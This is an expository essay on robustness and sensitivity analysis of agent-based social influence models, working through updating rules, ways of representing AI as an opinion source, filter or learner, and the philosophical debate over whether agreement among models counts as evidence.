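# Robustness and Global Sensitivity Analysis of Agent-Based Social Influence Models

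## How social influence models work and how AI enters them

Social influence models are mathematical models and computer simulations of how people change their opinions in response to one another. Psychologists, sociologists and statisticians have written them since the 1950s, and physicists later added many more. Since about 2025, researchers have used them to study what happens to the opinions and values of a population whose members talk to AI systems. Most are agent-based models, in which many simulated units, called agents, follow stated rules and the researcher observes the collective outcome. An agent usually stands for a person, and its opinion is a number, for example a position between 0 (against a policy) and 1 (in favour of it).

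Two such models can predict opposite outcomes from the same influence by the same system. Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, show this with personalization algorithms, the software a social network uses to show its users mostly content from people who resemble them. If people influence each other by passing on arguments, users who lean left hear mostly left-wing arguments and users who lean right hear mostly right-wing ones. Both groups grow more extreme, and the algorithm increases polarization. If people instead move towards opinions near their own and away from opinions they find too distant, the algorithm reduces polarization. It keeps opponents apart, so fewer people recoil from each other and the moderates gradually pull in the extremes. The predictions differ only because the models make different assumptions about how a person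 reacts to someone else's opinion. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on social media*, later used an online experiment to investigate which assumption fits real users.

A forecast about AI and public opinion may therefore follow from the mechanism under study or from a convenient assumption in one model. Researchers have two main ways to tell which. In robustness analysis, which comes from the philosophy of science, they replace a model's unrealistic assumptions with others and check whether the conclusion still follows. In global sensitivity analysis, which comes from statistics, they vary all of a model's inputs over their whole ranges and measure how much of the variation in the output is due to each. Both methods require knowing what goes into the model.

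### Updating rules

In *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, Chuang and Rogers (2023) describe every model of this kind with three functions. A selection function determines whom an agent hears, a message function turns the speaker's opinion into a message, and an updating rule changes the hearer's opinion. The updating rule is a formula that can take the opinions of other agents or of an AI as input. In the formulas below, $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of agent $i$ at step $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

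The oldest rule is averaging, which now usually carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \mu \sum_j w_{ij}\,\bigl(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\bigr)$$

The agent moves a fraction $\mu$ of the way towards the weighted average of the opinions it hears. If the network connects everyone, directly or through intermediaries, repeated averaging ends in consensus. The psychologist Robert Abelson saw a problem with this in 1964, because studies of real communities repeatedly found two opposed camps, and he wondered "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce them. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) reviews half a century of attempts to answer his question.

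Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen kept the averaging but gave each agent an anchor in its own initial opinion:

$$x_i(t+1) = (1 - s_i)\,x_i(0) + s_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

The number $s_i$ is the agent's susceptibility, the weight from 0 to 1 that a person gives to social input rather than to their own initial opinion. The rule reduces to DeGroot's when $s_i = 1$, because the initial opinion no longer acts as an anchor, and the agent keeps its initial opinion when $s_i = 0$. For values in between, a population typically settles into lasting disagreement, though it is milder than at the start because no opinion can leave the initial range.

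Bounded confidence is the rule that people ignore opinions too far from their own. For a meeting of two agents, with a confidence bound $\varepsilon$, it reads:

$$x_i(t+1) = \begin{cases} x_i(t) + \mu\,\bigl(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\bigr) & \text{if } |x_j(t) - x_i(t)| \le \varepsilon \\ x_i(t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Guillaume Deffuant and his co-authors let agents meet in pairs like this. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version, every agent adopts the average of all opinions within its bound at each step. Both versions can produce separate clusters that no longer influence each other, and the smaller the bound, the more clusters there are. *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2022) presents simulations of Deffuant's version with 1,000 agents, in which a bound of 0.5 leads to consensus and a bound of 0.2 leads to two opposed groups.

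Clusters under bounded confidence still lie inside the range of opinions with which the population began. Repulsion removes that limit. Flache and colleagues illustrate it with a weight that changes sign as the distance grows:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \mu\,\bigl(1 - 2\,|x_j(t) - x_i(t)|\bigr)\bigl(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\bigr)$$

The bracket containing the 2 is positive when two opinions are less than 0.5 apart, so the agent moves closer, and negative when they are more than 0.5 apart, so the agent moves away. Other versions leave a neutral zone between attraction and repulsion. The physics review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a model by Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard in which repulsion starts only at a second threshold, larger than the confidence bound.

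Under argument exchange, finally, people pass on reasons for or against something instead of their position on a scale. A person with a nuanced view may still hand over an argument that points firmly one way. The nearest thing to a single formula is what Chuang and Rogers call the reinforcement force, in which the hearer adds up the messages:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \mu \sum_j m_j(t)$$

Here $m_j(t)$ is positive for a message in favour and negative for a message against. In the simplest version, it equals the speaker's opinion minus the neutral midpoint, $x_j(t) - 0.5$. This is a rough representation that keeps an argument's direction and force but not its content. It still shows what distinguishes argument exchange, which is that the hearer's own opinion does not affect how far they move. Two people who already agree can therefore push each other to the end of the scale, which no form of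 averaging allows.

### One meeting, worked by hand

A person with an opinion of 0.2 meets an AI with an opinion of 0.9 and gives it a weight of 0.5. Under averaging, the person moves half the distance of 0.7, to 0.55. Under bounded confidence with a bound of 0.3, the AI has no influence because the distance exceeds the bound, and the person stays at 0.2. Under repulsion, the weight becomes 0.5 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.2, so the person shifts by −0.2 × 0.7 = −0.14 and ends at 0.06, further from the AI than before. Under argument exchange, the AI's message has a force of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the person moves by half of that, to 0.4.

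The table adds a second meeting with the same AI, and a second person, who starts at 0.8. The gap between the two people is 0.60 before either has met the AI.

| Updating rule | Person at 0.2, after one meeting | The same person, after two | Person at 0.8, after one meeting | Gap between the two people after one meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Averaging with an anchor | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
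| Bounded confidence (bound 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Repulsion | 0.06 | −0.23, or 0 if the scale ends there | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Argument exchange | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Depending on the rule, one AI with one position halves the disagreement between two people, leaves it unchanged, or widens it. The two kinds of averaging in the first two rows give identical numbers after one meeting, so an experimenter who measured opinions before and after a single conversation could not tell them apart. They differ from the second meeting onward. Without an anchor, the person keeps closing half the remaining distance and eventually reaches the AI's position of 0.9, so the long-term effect is total conversion. With an anchor, the shift is limited because the person stays at 0.55 however often they meet the AI.

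### Parameters, structural assumptions and artifacts

The numbers $\mu$, $\varepsilon$ and $s$ are parameters, which means they can vary without changing the form of the model's equations. A structural assumption is a choice about the form of the model, and the most important one is the updating rule. Others are easier to overlook, such as whether opinions lie on a continuous scale or are a choice between distinct options, whether agents meet in pairs or all at once, and what happens when a formula produces an opinion beyond the end of the scale.

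How minor a structural assumption looks is not a reliable guide to its effect on a model's results. Flache and colleagues report that the number of agents who interact at once makes little difference to the main behaviour of bounded confidence models. By contrast, replacing a continuous opinion scale with distinct options can overturn the outcome, even when influence only makes people more alike, because agents can no longer settle on an intermediate opinion. For example, if each agent adopts the majority view among its neighbours, local majorities with opposite opinions can persist indefinitely in a connected network.

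The line between the two categories depends partly on how a modeller writes the equations. Peralta and colleagues describe one influence factor that covers three behaviours: at 0 a person keeps their opinion, between 0 and 1 they compromise, and at 1 they adopt the other's opinion. Similarly, when opinions range from 0 to 1, a confidence bound of 1 turns bounded confidence into plain averaging. But no value of $\mu$ between 0 and 1 and no value of $\varepsilon$ makes an agent in Deffuant's model move away from another agent's opinion. Varying a model's parameters explores the consequences of one form, but it can't produce forms that the equations exclude.

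An artifact is a model result produced by an assumption that does not represent the mechanism under study. The repulsion row of the table shows how one can arise. The second meeting moves the person to −0.23, which is outside the 0 to 1 scale. Many modellers cut off such values at the nearest end of the scale. Opponents who keep meeting then collect at exactly 0 and 1, and polarization rises to a maximum and stops. Without the cut-off, the two camps would keep moving apart forever. The stability is therefore an artifact of the cut-off and is not evidence that repulsion drives societies to a stable maximum of polarization.

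Whether a result is an artifact depends on what the modeller claims to be studying. The same cut-off can be legitimate in a model of answers to a fixed-scale survey, because respondents cannot tick a box beyond the last one.

### Three ways of representing AI

An AI can enter a social influence model as another speaker, as something that alters messages between speakers, or as a speaker with its own updating rule.

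The simplest version is a source with a fixed position. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe the general device, a few hard-coded agents in a population that otherwise adapts, and modellers had long used it for opinion leaders and mass media. If $p$ is the AI's position and $a$ is the AI share, that is, the fraction, from 0 to 1, of a person's social input that comes from the AI's position, then the anchored rule becomes:

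$$x_i(t+1) = (1 - s)\,x_i(0) + s\,\Bigl[(1 - a) \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + a\,p\Bigr]$$

Suppose a person starts at 0.2, their friends average 0.4, and an AI is at 0.9, with $s = 0.5$ and $a = 0.2$. The social input is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, so the person's next opinion is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. Without the AI it would have been 0.30. The AI's direct weight in the new opinion is $s \times a$, which is 0.1 here. The meeting worked by hand above is the case $s = 0.5$, $a = 1$. From here on, $s$ and $a$ keep these meanings, but notation varies across papers. The letter λ stands for susceptibility in the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025), for its opposite, stubbornness, in one of the AI models below, and for the AI's learning speed in another.

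The effect of $a$ depends on the rest of the update rule. With $s = 1$ nobody has an anchor, and the largest distance between any agent and the AI shrinks by at least the fraction $a$ at every step. Everyone therefore ends at the AI's position even if $a$ is 0.01, though a smaller $a$ makes this take longer. With an anchor, $a$ affects both where people end up and how fast they get there. Under bounded confidence, a stronger signal from a fixed source can win over fewer people. Flache and colleagues recount a result of Hegselmann and Krause in which the people who hear such a signal move away so quickly that the majority, who do not hear it, are no longer in range to be influenced by them and stay behind.

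In the second representation the AI is a filter that alters messages between people, as when a language model polishes a post before others read it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, build such a model on the anchored rule, having found that language models shift the stance of people's posts even under instructions to preserve the meaning. Other agents react to a transformed opinion $y_j$ instead of to $x_j$. If the transformation is linear, one can write it as

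$$y_j(t) = (1 - a)\,x_j(t) + a\,p$$

where $p$ is now the one opinion that the filter leaves unchanged. Since each agent's weights add up to 1, averaging these messages gives $(1-a)\sum_j w_{ij}x_j(t) + a\,p$, exactly the term in square brackets above. Tsirtsis and colleagues accordingly describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" with a persistent opinion. A filter and a fixed source look like quite different pictures of what AI does, and under these assumptions they are the same equation.

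The equivalence needs all of the assumptions. It fails if the transformation is not linear. If only some people use the AI, the share $a$ differs from person to person, depending on who their friends are. The equivalence also fails under bounded confidence. Suppose a person at 0.2 has a friend at 0.3, and the bound is 0.3. A separate AI at 0.9 is out of range, and the friend's influence continues as before. A filter that moves every message halfway towards 0.9 turns the friend's 0.3 into 0.6, which is also out of range, so the friend loses all influence on the person. The person's 0.2 reaches the friend as 0.55, which is within the friend's bound, and draws the friend upwards, away from the person. *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (2026) places an AI intermediary inside a nonlinear model, where the equivalence with an invisible neighbour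 cannot be assumed either.

The third representation is a learner that absorbs its users' opinions and returns them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give every person an assistant with its own estimate $p_i$ of that person's values. Reduced to the two parts that concern the AI, their model is:

$$p_i(t+1) = (1 - \lambda)\,p_i(t) + \lambda\,x_i(t)$$
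$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \mu\,\bigl(p_i(t) - x_i(t)\bigr)$$

The assistant's estimate follows the person at a learning rate λ, and the person moves towards the estimate at a strength $\mu$, which Tomašev and colleagues write as α and call alignment strength. An assistant that agrees with its user exerts no pull until the user changes. Suppose that the person and the estimate both start at 0.2, and an experience moves the person to 0.6. With $\mu = 0.5$ and λ = 0.1, the person moves back to 0.4, then to 0.32, and the two meet at about 0.27. The fraction of the change that survives is $\lambda/(\mu + \lambda)$, here one sixth, so for a given $\mu$, an assistant that learns more slowly undoes more of the change. The full model also includes random exploration, the influence of neighbours and a pull from social conditions, each of which alters that fraction.

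Tomašev and colleagues compare their assistant to the anchor in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, except that this anchor follows the person's opinion with a delay instead of staying at the initial opinion. A fixed source pulls everyone towards one opinion, whereas the effect of an AI that learns depends on whose opinions it learns. The simulation study *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) includes the information a language model has about its users among the factors that determine its influence on a group. Suppose two people hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8. If each has a personal assistant with an accurate estimate of their opinion, neither opinion changes. If both instead use a single AI that has learned their average, 0.5, and give it a weight of 0.5, one meeting moves them to 0.35 and 0.65, which halves their disagreement.

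## What it means for a model's conclusion to be robust

A model's conclusion is robust if it still follows when the assumptions behind it change. This use of the word comes from ecology. According to Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, a faithful model of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore simplify, and like modellers of opinions, they cannot always tell whether a result comes from the subject they are studying or from a simplification. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, which he called a robust theorem, that result is relatively free of the details of any one model.

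His main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Three of his models lead to this result. The first has two distinct environments, and each type of organism does worse the further conditions are from its ideal. The second has a continuous range of environments, and the species has a fixed total of fitness to spread over them. In both, he looked for the best possible population and ignored heredity, so the third model adds a gene with two variants.

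Levins contrasted this with a theorem he called fragile, that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. It follows from the logistic equation, $dx/dt = rx(K-x)/K$, in which a population $x$ grows at rate $r$ towards a ceiling $K$ set by the environment. In this equation, a high $r$ makes the population recover faster, but also makes it fall faster whenever the ceiling drops. Subtracting a term $px$ for deaths from predators can reverse the result. With a constant ceiling, for instance, the population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which rises with $r$.

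Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the word "robust" to anything that stays the same across several ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it, provided that these are at least partly independent. His reason was that such agreement makes error less likely. If each of ten steps in an argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, the whole argument is sound with a probability of only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. But if three independent arguments support the same conclusion and each has a 40% chance of failing, the probability that all three fail is $0.4^3$, or about 6%. This calculation depends on independence, and Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly presume that their routes to a result are independent. Philosophers still dispute whether models that share assumptions can be independent enough for their agreement to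 count as evidence.

### Models, measurements and real systems

Wimsatt's definition covers agreement among measurements as well as agreement among models. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) gives the standard example of agreement among measurements, Avogadro's constant, which fixes the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. Different experiments produced the same value, and philosophers often cite this agreement as proof that molecules exist. The equivalent for opinions would be a survey, a secret ballot and an analysis of private messages that all showed the same shift. These methods all rely on observing people, whereas derivational robustness, a term the paper takes from the philosopher James Woodward, concerns only what follows from models. A conclusion is robust in this sense if it still follows when other assumptions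 replace a model's unrealistic ones.

Stability, by contrast, is a property of the system that the model represents. Suppose a town has reached agreement at 0.4 by DeGroot averaging, and one resident starts to consult an AI with a fixed position of 0.9. If the network is connected, the whole town eventually moves to 0.9, so its agreement is unstable. This conclusion is still derivationally robust, because it holds for every connected network and any positive weight the resident gives to the AI.

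### Weisberg's procedure

Levins left the method rather vague, and Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned it into a procedure with four steps. He illustrated it with models of predators and prey. The simplest of these, by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, is:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

Here $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate $r$, predators die at rate $m$, $a$ is the rate of capture, and $b$ is the rate at which captured prey turn into new predators. The two populations cycle forever around the averages $\hat V = m/(ab)$ and $\hat P = r/a$, so the ratio of average predators to average prey is $\hat P/\hat V = rb/m$. A pesticide that harms both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so prey become more abundant relative to predators. Ecologists call this effect the Volterra principle.

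The first step is to collect similar but distinct models and look for a result they share. Weisberg adds a limit $K$ on the number of prey, which replaces $rV$ with $r(1 - V/K)V$. The endless cycles disappear, so they were not robust. The ratio becomes $rb/m - r/(aK)$, which still falls when $r$ drops and $m$ rises. Another model, which limits how much predators can eat, gives the same result.

In the second step, the modeller looks for the common core, the shared assumptions that generate the result. In the predator models, the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. A robust theorem, in Weisberg's sense, states that if the common core is present, the result will occur, other things being equal.

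In the third step, the modeller interprets this purely mathematical result as a claim about real things, for example by specifying which animals and chemicals the symbols stand for. In the fourth, the modeller varies the situation further to find out what breaks the link between core and result. With enough variation, the modeller can replace the vague clause "other things being equal" with a list of specific conditions. Applying the theorem to a particular lake still requires showing that the common core is present there and that nothing overrides it.

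### Parameter, structural and representational robustness

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of robustness by what the modeller changes. One claim about bounded confidence, that influence never moves anyone's opinion outside the population's initial range, can illustrate all three.

Parameter robustness means that a result holds for different values of the model's parameters. The claim about the range holds for every confidence bound and every $\mu$ from 0 to 1, because each move ends at or between two existing opinions. Consensus in the same model is not robust in this sense, because a small confidence bound splits the population.

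Structural robustness means that a result still holds when the model's structural assumptions change. For example, opinions stay within their initial range under bounded confidence. This remains true if anchored averaging replaces bounded confidence, but opinions can leave that range if repulsion replaces it. The result is therefore structurally robust only across rules of attraction.

A result is representationally robust if it still holds under a different kind of mathematics or simulation. Instead of following 1,000 simulated agents, a modeller can write an equation for the fraction of the population that holds each opinion. When people with opinions of 0.2 and 0.4 meet, some of the population shifts from those values to values between them, and the claim holds again. Weisberg and Reisman made the opposite change for the Volterra principle, from equations for whole populations to simulations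 of individual animals. They report that the principle has all three kinds of robustness.

The handbook chapter *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) suggests that representational changes may be most useful when a result fails to reappear, because the failure can expose an unnoticed assumption. It also warns that some authors call a test of parameter robustness "sensitivity analysis", a term that in statistics covers more than checking whether a result stays the same.

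Houkes and Vaesen argue in *Robust!* that the results of the three kinds of robustness test cannot be combined into a single robust theorem. A parameter test, for example, cannot reveal a common core, because the models it compares differ only in their parameter values.

### Three roles for an assumption

To decide which assumptions to replace, a modeller has to know what each one is for. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni distinguish three roles:

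- Substantial assumptions describe the causal mechanism that the modeller wants to make claims about. The modeller hopes that they are realistic.
- Galilean assumptions remove a factor that probably does have an effect, so that the mechanism can be studied in isolation.
- Tractability assumptions make the mathematics solvable. They are usually false, and the modeller hopes that this does no harm. Often no realistic substitute exists, so the only available test is to replace one falsehood with a different one.

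In an averaging model, the assumption that people move towards the opinions they hear is substantial. The assumption that no news reaches them from outside is Galilean, and the assumption that they all update at the same instant is a tractability assumption. A single line of the model can contain both a substantial assumption, that people move towards others, and one made mainly for convenience, that they move in exact proportion to the distance between their opinions.

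Kuorikoski and colleagues illustrate the division with Paul Krugman's model of why industry gathers in one region. Its mechanism requires goods to be costly to transport. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that a fraction of every shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. Later economists used a linear transport cost and a different formula for consumers' preferences, and industry still gathered under the same conditions. The result therefore depends on the cost of transport and not on the melting. Other economists added a cost for transporting farm products, which the original model had left out, and found that industry stays dispersed when this cost is high. Kuorikoski and colleagues do not count this against Krugman's mechanism, because the original model had removed a real factor by a Galilean assumption and restoring it revealed an additional force.

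Replacing a substantial assumption does not test for artifacts at all. If a modeller replaces attraction with repulsion and consensus disappears, the mechanism itself has changed, and the comparison shows only that two mechanisms have different effects. A test for artifacts has to hold the mechanism fixed and change the rest. In symbols, with $C$ for the common core, $V_1$ to $V_n$ for alternative sets of other assumptions, $R$ for the result, and $\vdash$ for "logically implies":

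$$C \wedge V_1 \vdash R, \qquad C \wedge V_2 \vdash R, \qquad \ldots, \qquad C \wedge V_n \vdash R$$

Usually $C$ alone does not imply $R$, because a mechanism needs some mathematical form before anything follows from it. Modellers can rarely list every possible $V$, so robustness is normally a matter of degree. Kuorikoski and colleagues mention the Volterra principle as an exception, because a mathematical proof eventually showed that it does not depend on its problematic assumptions. Consensus under averaging can also be proved in general.

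### Consensus under repeated averaging

The claim to test is that repeated averaging on a connected network produces consensus. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara start with opinions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Ann and Cara hear only Ben, and Ben weights them equally. In each round, everyone moves halfway ($\mu = 0.5$) towards what they hear. Their opinions are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 after one round, and 0.375, 0.45 and 0.525 after two. The gap between Ann and Cara halves every round, and all three opinions converge to 0.45.

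The table shows where they end up if the network, the weights or the rule changes.

| Version | Ann | Ben | Cara | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting opinions | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Averaging, Ben in the middle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Averaging, all three hear each other equally | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0 |
| Averaging, Ben in the middle with nine times more weight on Cara than on Ann | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
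| Averaging with an anchor, Ben in the middle, $s = 0.9$ | 0.423 | 0.447 | 0.483 | 0.06 |
| Averaging with an anchor, Ben in the middle, $s = 0.5$ | 0.317 | 0.433 | 0.617 | 0.30 |

The group still reaches consensus when the network and weights change, but it agrees on a different opinion. The prediction of consensus is therefore robust to these changes, unlike the prediction that the group will agree on 0.45.

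In the common core, each agent moves part of the way towards the opinions it hears, every opinion can reach every agent directly or through intermediaries, and nothing else acts on opinions. Consensus follows because an average can't exceed the highest opinion or fall below the lowest, so the range of opinions never widens. In a connected network of $n$ people, everyone's opinion has reached everyone else after at most $n - 1$ rounds. Over each such stretch, the range shrinks by at least some fixed fraction, so it approaches zero. The same result holds for any continuous rule that places an agent's new opinion strictly between the lowest and highest of its own and its neighbours' opinions whenever these differ, so movement need not be proportional to distance.

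Consensus can fail because two groups with no link between them each agree on something different. Bounded confidence can split a population this way as the model runs. Consensus can also fail at $\mu = 1$, when everyone abandons their own opinion. With Ben in the middle, Ann and Cara move to 0.4 and Ben to 0.5. In the next round, Ann and Cara move to 0.5 and Ben to 0.4, and they keep swapping forever. If they update one at a time in random order, they stop swapping and reach consensus. The endless swapping is therefore an artifact of simultaneous updating, which is assumed for tractability.

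In the last two rows of the table, which use Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, the anchor prevents the three from ever agreeing. The remaining gap between Ann and Cara is $(1 - s) \times 0.6$, so consensus returns only if $s$ is exactly 1. A weak anchor leaves only a small gap here, but this near-consensus is not robust to a change of network. In a chain of 200 people who each hear only their immediate neighbours, with the first half starting at 0.2 and the second half at 0.8, an anchor with $s = 0.99$ leaves the two ends almost exactly where they began.

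### What the anchor's effect means

Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that a failure of robustness can always be read in two ways. Either a tractability assumption was driving the result, or the failure suggests a new hypothesis about a cause at work in the real system. Modellers can choose between these readings by considering how much they believed the assumption beforehand and whether the result's dependence on it makes sense as a claim about the world.

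If a modeller uses DeGroot's rule, with $s = 1$ for everyone, only to simplify the algebra, the missing anchor is a tractability assumption. The conclusion that social influence in general leads to consensus is then an artifact of that assumption, because an equally simple model of influence leads to lasting disagreement.

If the anchor represents something people do, the failure is informative, and the original theorem still holds in a narrower form, in which averaging produces consensus among people who have no lasting attachment to their initial opinions. The third part of the common core already included this condition in the words "nothing else acts on opinions". A modeller who knew that people have such attachments and left them out to study averaging alone made a Galilean assumption, as Krugman did with his farm products. A modeller who believes that people have no such attachments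 made a substantial assumption, and the anchored rule is then a rival theory of the same people. More modelling cannot settle that dispute, which requires data on how much people's later opinions depend on their initial ones.

The second reading is more plausible, because the anchor has a clear empirical meaning and researchers can try to measure $s$. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen discuss a similar case, models of scientific communities in which scientists stick with their preferred theory for a while after learning that another looks better. They write that whether to include such inertia is an empirical issue, because it may be more typical of some kinds of research than of others.

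The anchored rule also assumes, for convenience, that the anchor never moves. If each person's anchor instead slowly follows their current opinion, as the AI assistant does in Tomašev and colleagues' model, it behaves like another averaging agent with a link to and from its owner. The enlarged network is connected, the conditions of the consensus theorem hold again, and everyone eventually agrees, however slowly the anchors move. Lasting disagreement among people who influence each other in this way therefore requires an attachment that never fades. If the attachment fades, consensus is only delayed, though the delay could be longer than any period a modeller cares about.

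## Whether agreement among models is evidence

Repeated averaging produces consensus in many versions of the model, yet real communities often stay divided. A robust conclusion can therefore be false of the people the model is meant to describe. Since 1993, philosophers have debated whether agreement among models still confirms a conclusion, in the sense of making it more probable, even if it remains unlikely.

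The main defences of robustness combine into one argument:

1. Several models share a common core, and there is separate reason to think that the core is roughly true of the real system.
2. The models' other assumptions are false, but in different ways.
3. All the models yield the same result.
4. The result therefore probably comes from the core and not from a particular false assumption.
5. The result is therefore more likely to hold in the real system than it seemed before anyone compared the models.

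### Agreement among false models

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) asked what follows logically when several models imply the same result. If one of the models is true, the result is true, even if nobody knows which model that is. If every model is false, the result may be true or false. So if nobody knows whether any of the models is true, their agreement doesn't prove the result.

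Agreement among models is easiest to imagine as evidence when the models differ only in the value of a parameter. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen discuss Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In an extended version, residents consider everyone within a certain distance. If a result holds for every possible distance, it holds for any real city that one of these models describes correctly. But none of them describes a real city correctly, because they all place residents on a grid like a checkerboard.

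Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, objected that this analysis treats each model as a single statement that is either true or false, whereas most scientific models are partly true. He separated the common core $C$ from the other assumptions. If $C$ implies the result $R$ together with each of the alternatives $V_1$ to $V_n$, then it does so whenever at least one of them is true:

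$$C \wedge (V_1 \vee V_2 \vee \ldots \vee V_n) \vdash R$$

If the list contains every admissible alternative, one of them must be true, so $C$ alone implies $R$. If the list is incomplete, a wider range of alternatives still increases confidence that $C$ implies $R$. A modeller may then claim that $C$ *usually* implies $R$. Levins thought this kind of claim unexciting as mathematics but possibly good biology.

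Orzack and Sober also worried that robustness offered a way to the truth without observation. Levins denied this, arguing that observation enters when the modeller chooses a core and plausible alternatives, and again when someone tests the predictions. His reply therefore works only if the core has some independent support. For example, the core of the consensus theorem includes the condition that only social influence acts on opinions. Where that condition is false, any number of averaging models can agree on a wrong result.

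Weisberg answered Orzack and Sober similarly. Agreement among models supports only his robust theorem, the claim that the result follows if the core holds. To support the core itself, he relies on what he calls "low-level confirmation" of the central modelling assumptions, which comparing models cannot provide.

### Falsehoods that no model replaces

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni made the more modest claim in 2010 that if a result still holds after modelers replace a false assumption, the result is less likely to have depended on that assumption.

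Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in 2011 that a robust theorem cannot identify a real causal mechanism as long as the family of models behind it keeps false assumptions that nobody has replaced, and that every family keeps some. They required "absolute" robustness, in which the modeller tries alternatives to every questionable assumption and the alternatives include a true one. One of their examples was Henry Horn's model of how tree species succeed one another in a forest. Horn showed that his result did not depend on the false assumption that a new tree instantly replaces each dead one, but he left other false assumptions in place. Another example was the revenue equivalence theorem, which states roughly that different kinds of auction earn the seller the same revenue on average. It holds under many variations but fails if the bidders' valuations are not independent, as when they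 are all guessing the value of the same oil field.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answered that only reality could pass the test of absolute robustness. By that standard, a model with a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They agreed that Horn's single check was insufficient, because they thought confidence grows gradually as a community of modellers replaces more assumptions. They did not accept the auction theorem as a counterexample, because robustness analysis had shown that the theorem depends on an assumption known to be false, which is a reason not to trust the theorem.

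The reply shows that a completely true model is not required, but a weaker form of the objection still holds. If every model in the family shares a false assumption, that assumption may be producing the result, and comparing the models with one another cannot reveal this. The evidential value of agreement therefore depends on which false assumptions the modellers replaced, not just on how many models they built.

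Kuorikoski and colleagues also conceded that modelling without new data is not empirical confirmation, and that robustness is useful only if the core is at least reasonably realistic. They see modelling as a fallible way of reasoning from causal assumptions to causal conclusions, and robustness analysis as a way to make that reasoning more reliable. They write that whether to call the resulting increase in confidence confirmation is "largely a terminological matter". Plutynski (2004) had made a similar compromise in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, calling robustness analysis a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

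### Moving existing evidence onto the common core

Robustness can also affect how existing data bear on a conclusion. Orzack and Sober argued that direct evidence for a result supports it equally strongly whether or not the result is robust. Lehtinen (2015), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, accepted this but pointed out that a model has many results, and that evidence for one can indirectly support another if both come from the same assumptions. Robustness analysis helps establish whether the results share those assumptions.

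His heavily simplified example comes from climate science. Models in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reproduced past global temperatures, but their Arctic summer sea ice melted too slowly. They also predicted further warming, for which there could be no direct evidence yet. The temperature record supports that forecast only if the forecast rests on the same assumptions as the simulated past temperatures. The sea ice error counts against the forecast if the assumptions behind the error also produce the forecast.

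By the panel's next report, in 2013, about a quarter of the models simulated the sea ice correctly, using changed components for the atmosphere and the ice. In Lehtinen's reconstruction, these models still reproduced past temperatures and predicted warming. The old components had therefore contributed to the error about ice but were not needed for the forecast. The remaining assumptions, including the effect of greenhouse gases, became more likely to be responsible for both the correct temperatures and the forecast. The temperature record now supported the forecast more strongly, and the error about ice counted less against it, although neither set of observations had changed.

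The same reasoning can also lower confidence in a result. If further modelling had traced the error about ice to the assumptions behind the warming forecast, the forecast's robustness would have been a reason to doubt it. Agreement among models cannot change confidence in this way if no observations bear on any of their results. Lehtinen suggests that philosophers disagree about robustness partly because they have generalized from different cases.

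His method is limited in practice because assumptions may produce a result only in combination. Checking every combination of six assumptions with two versions each would take 64 models, and climate models contain thousands of assumptions. Opinion models are much smaller, but researchers have rarely tested them against data, so there are few confirmed results from which support could be transferred.

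### Independence

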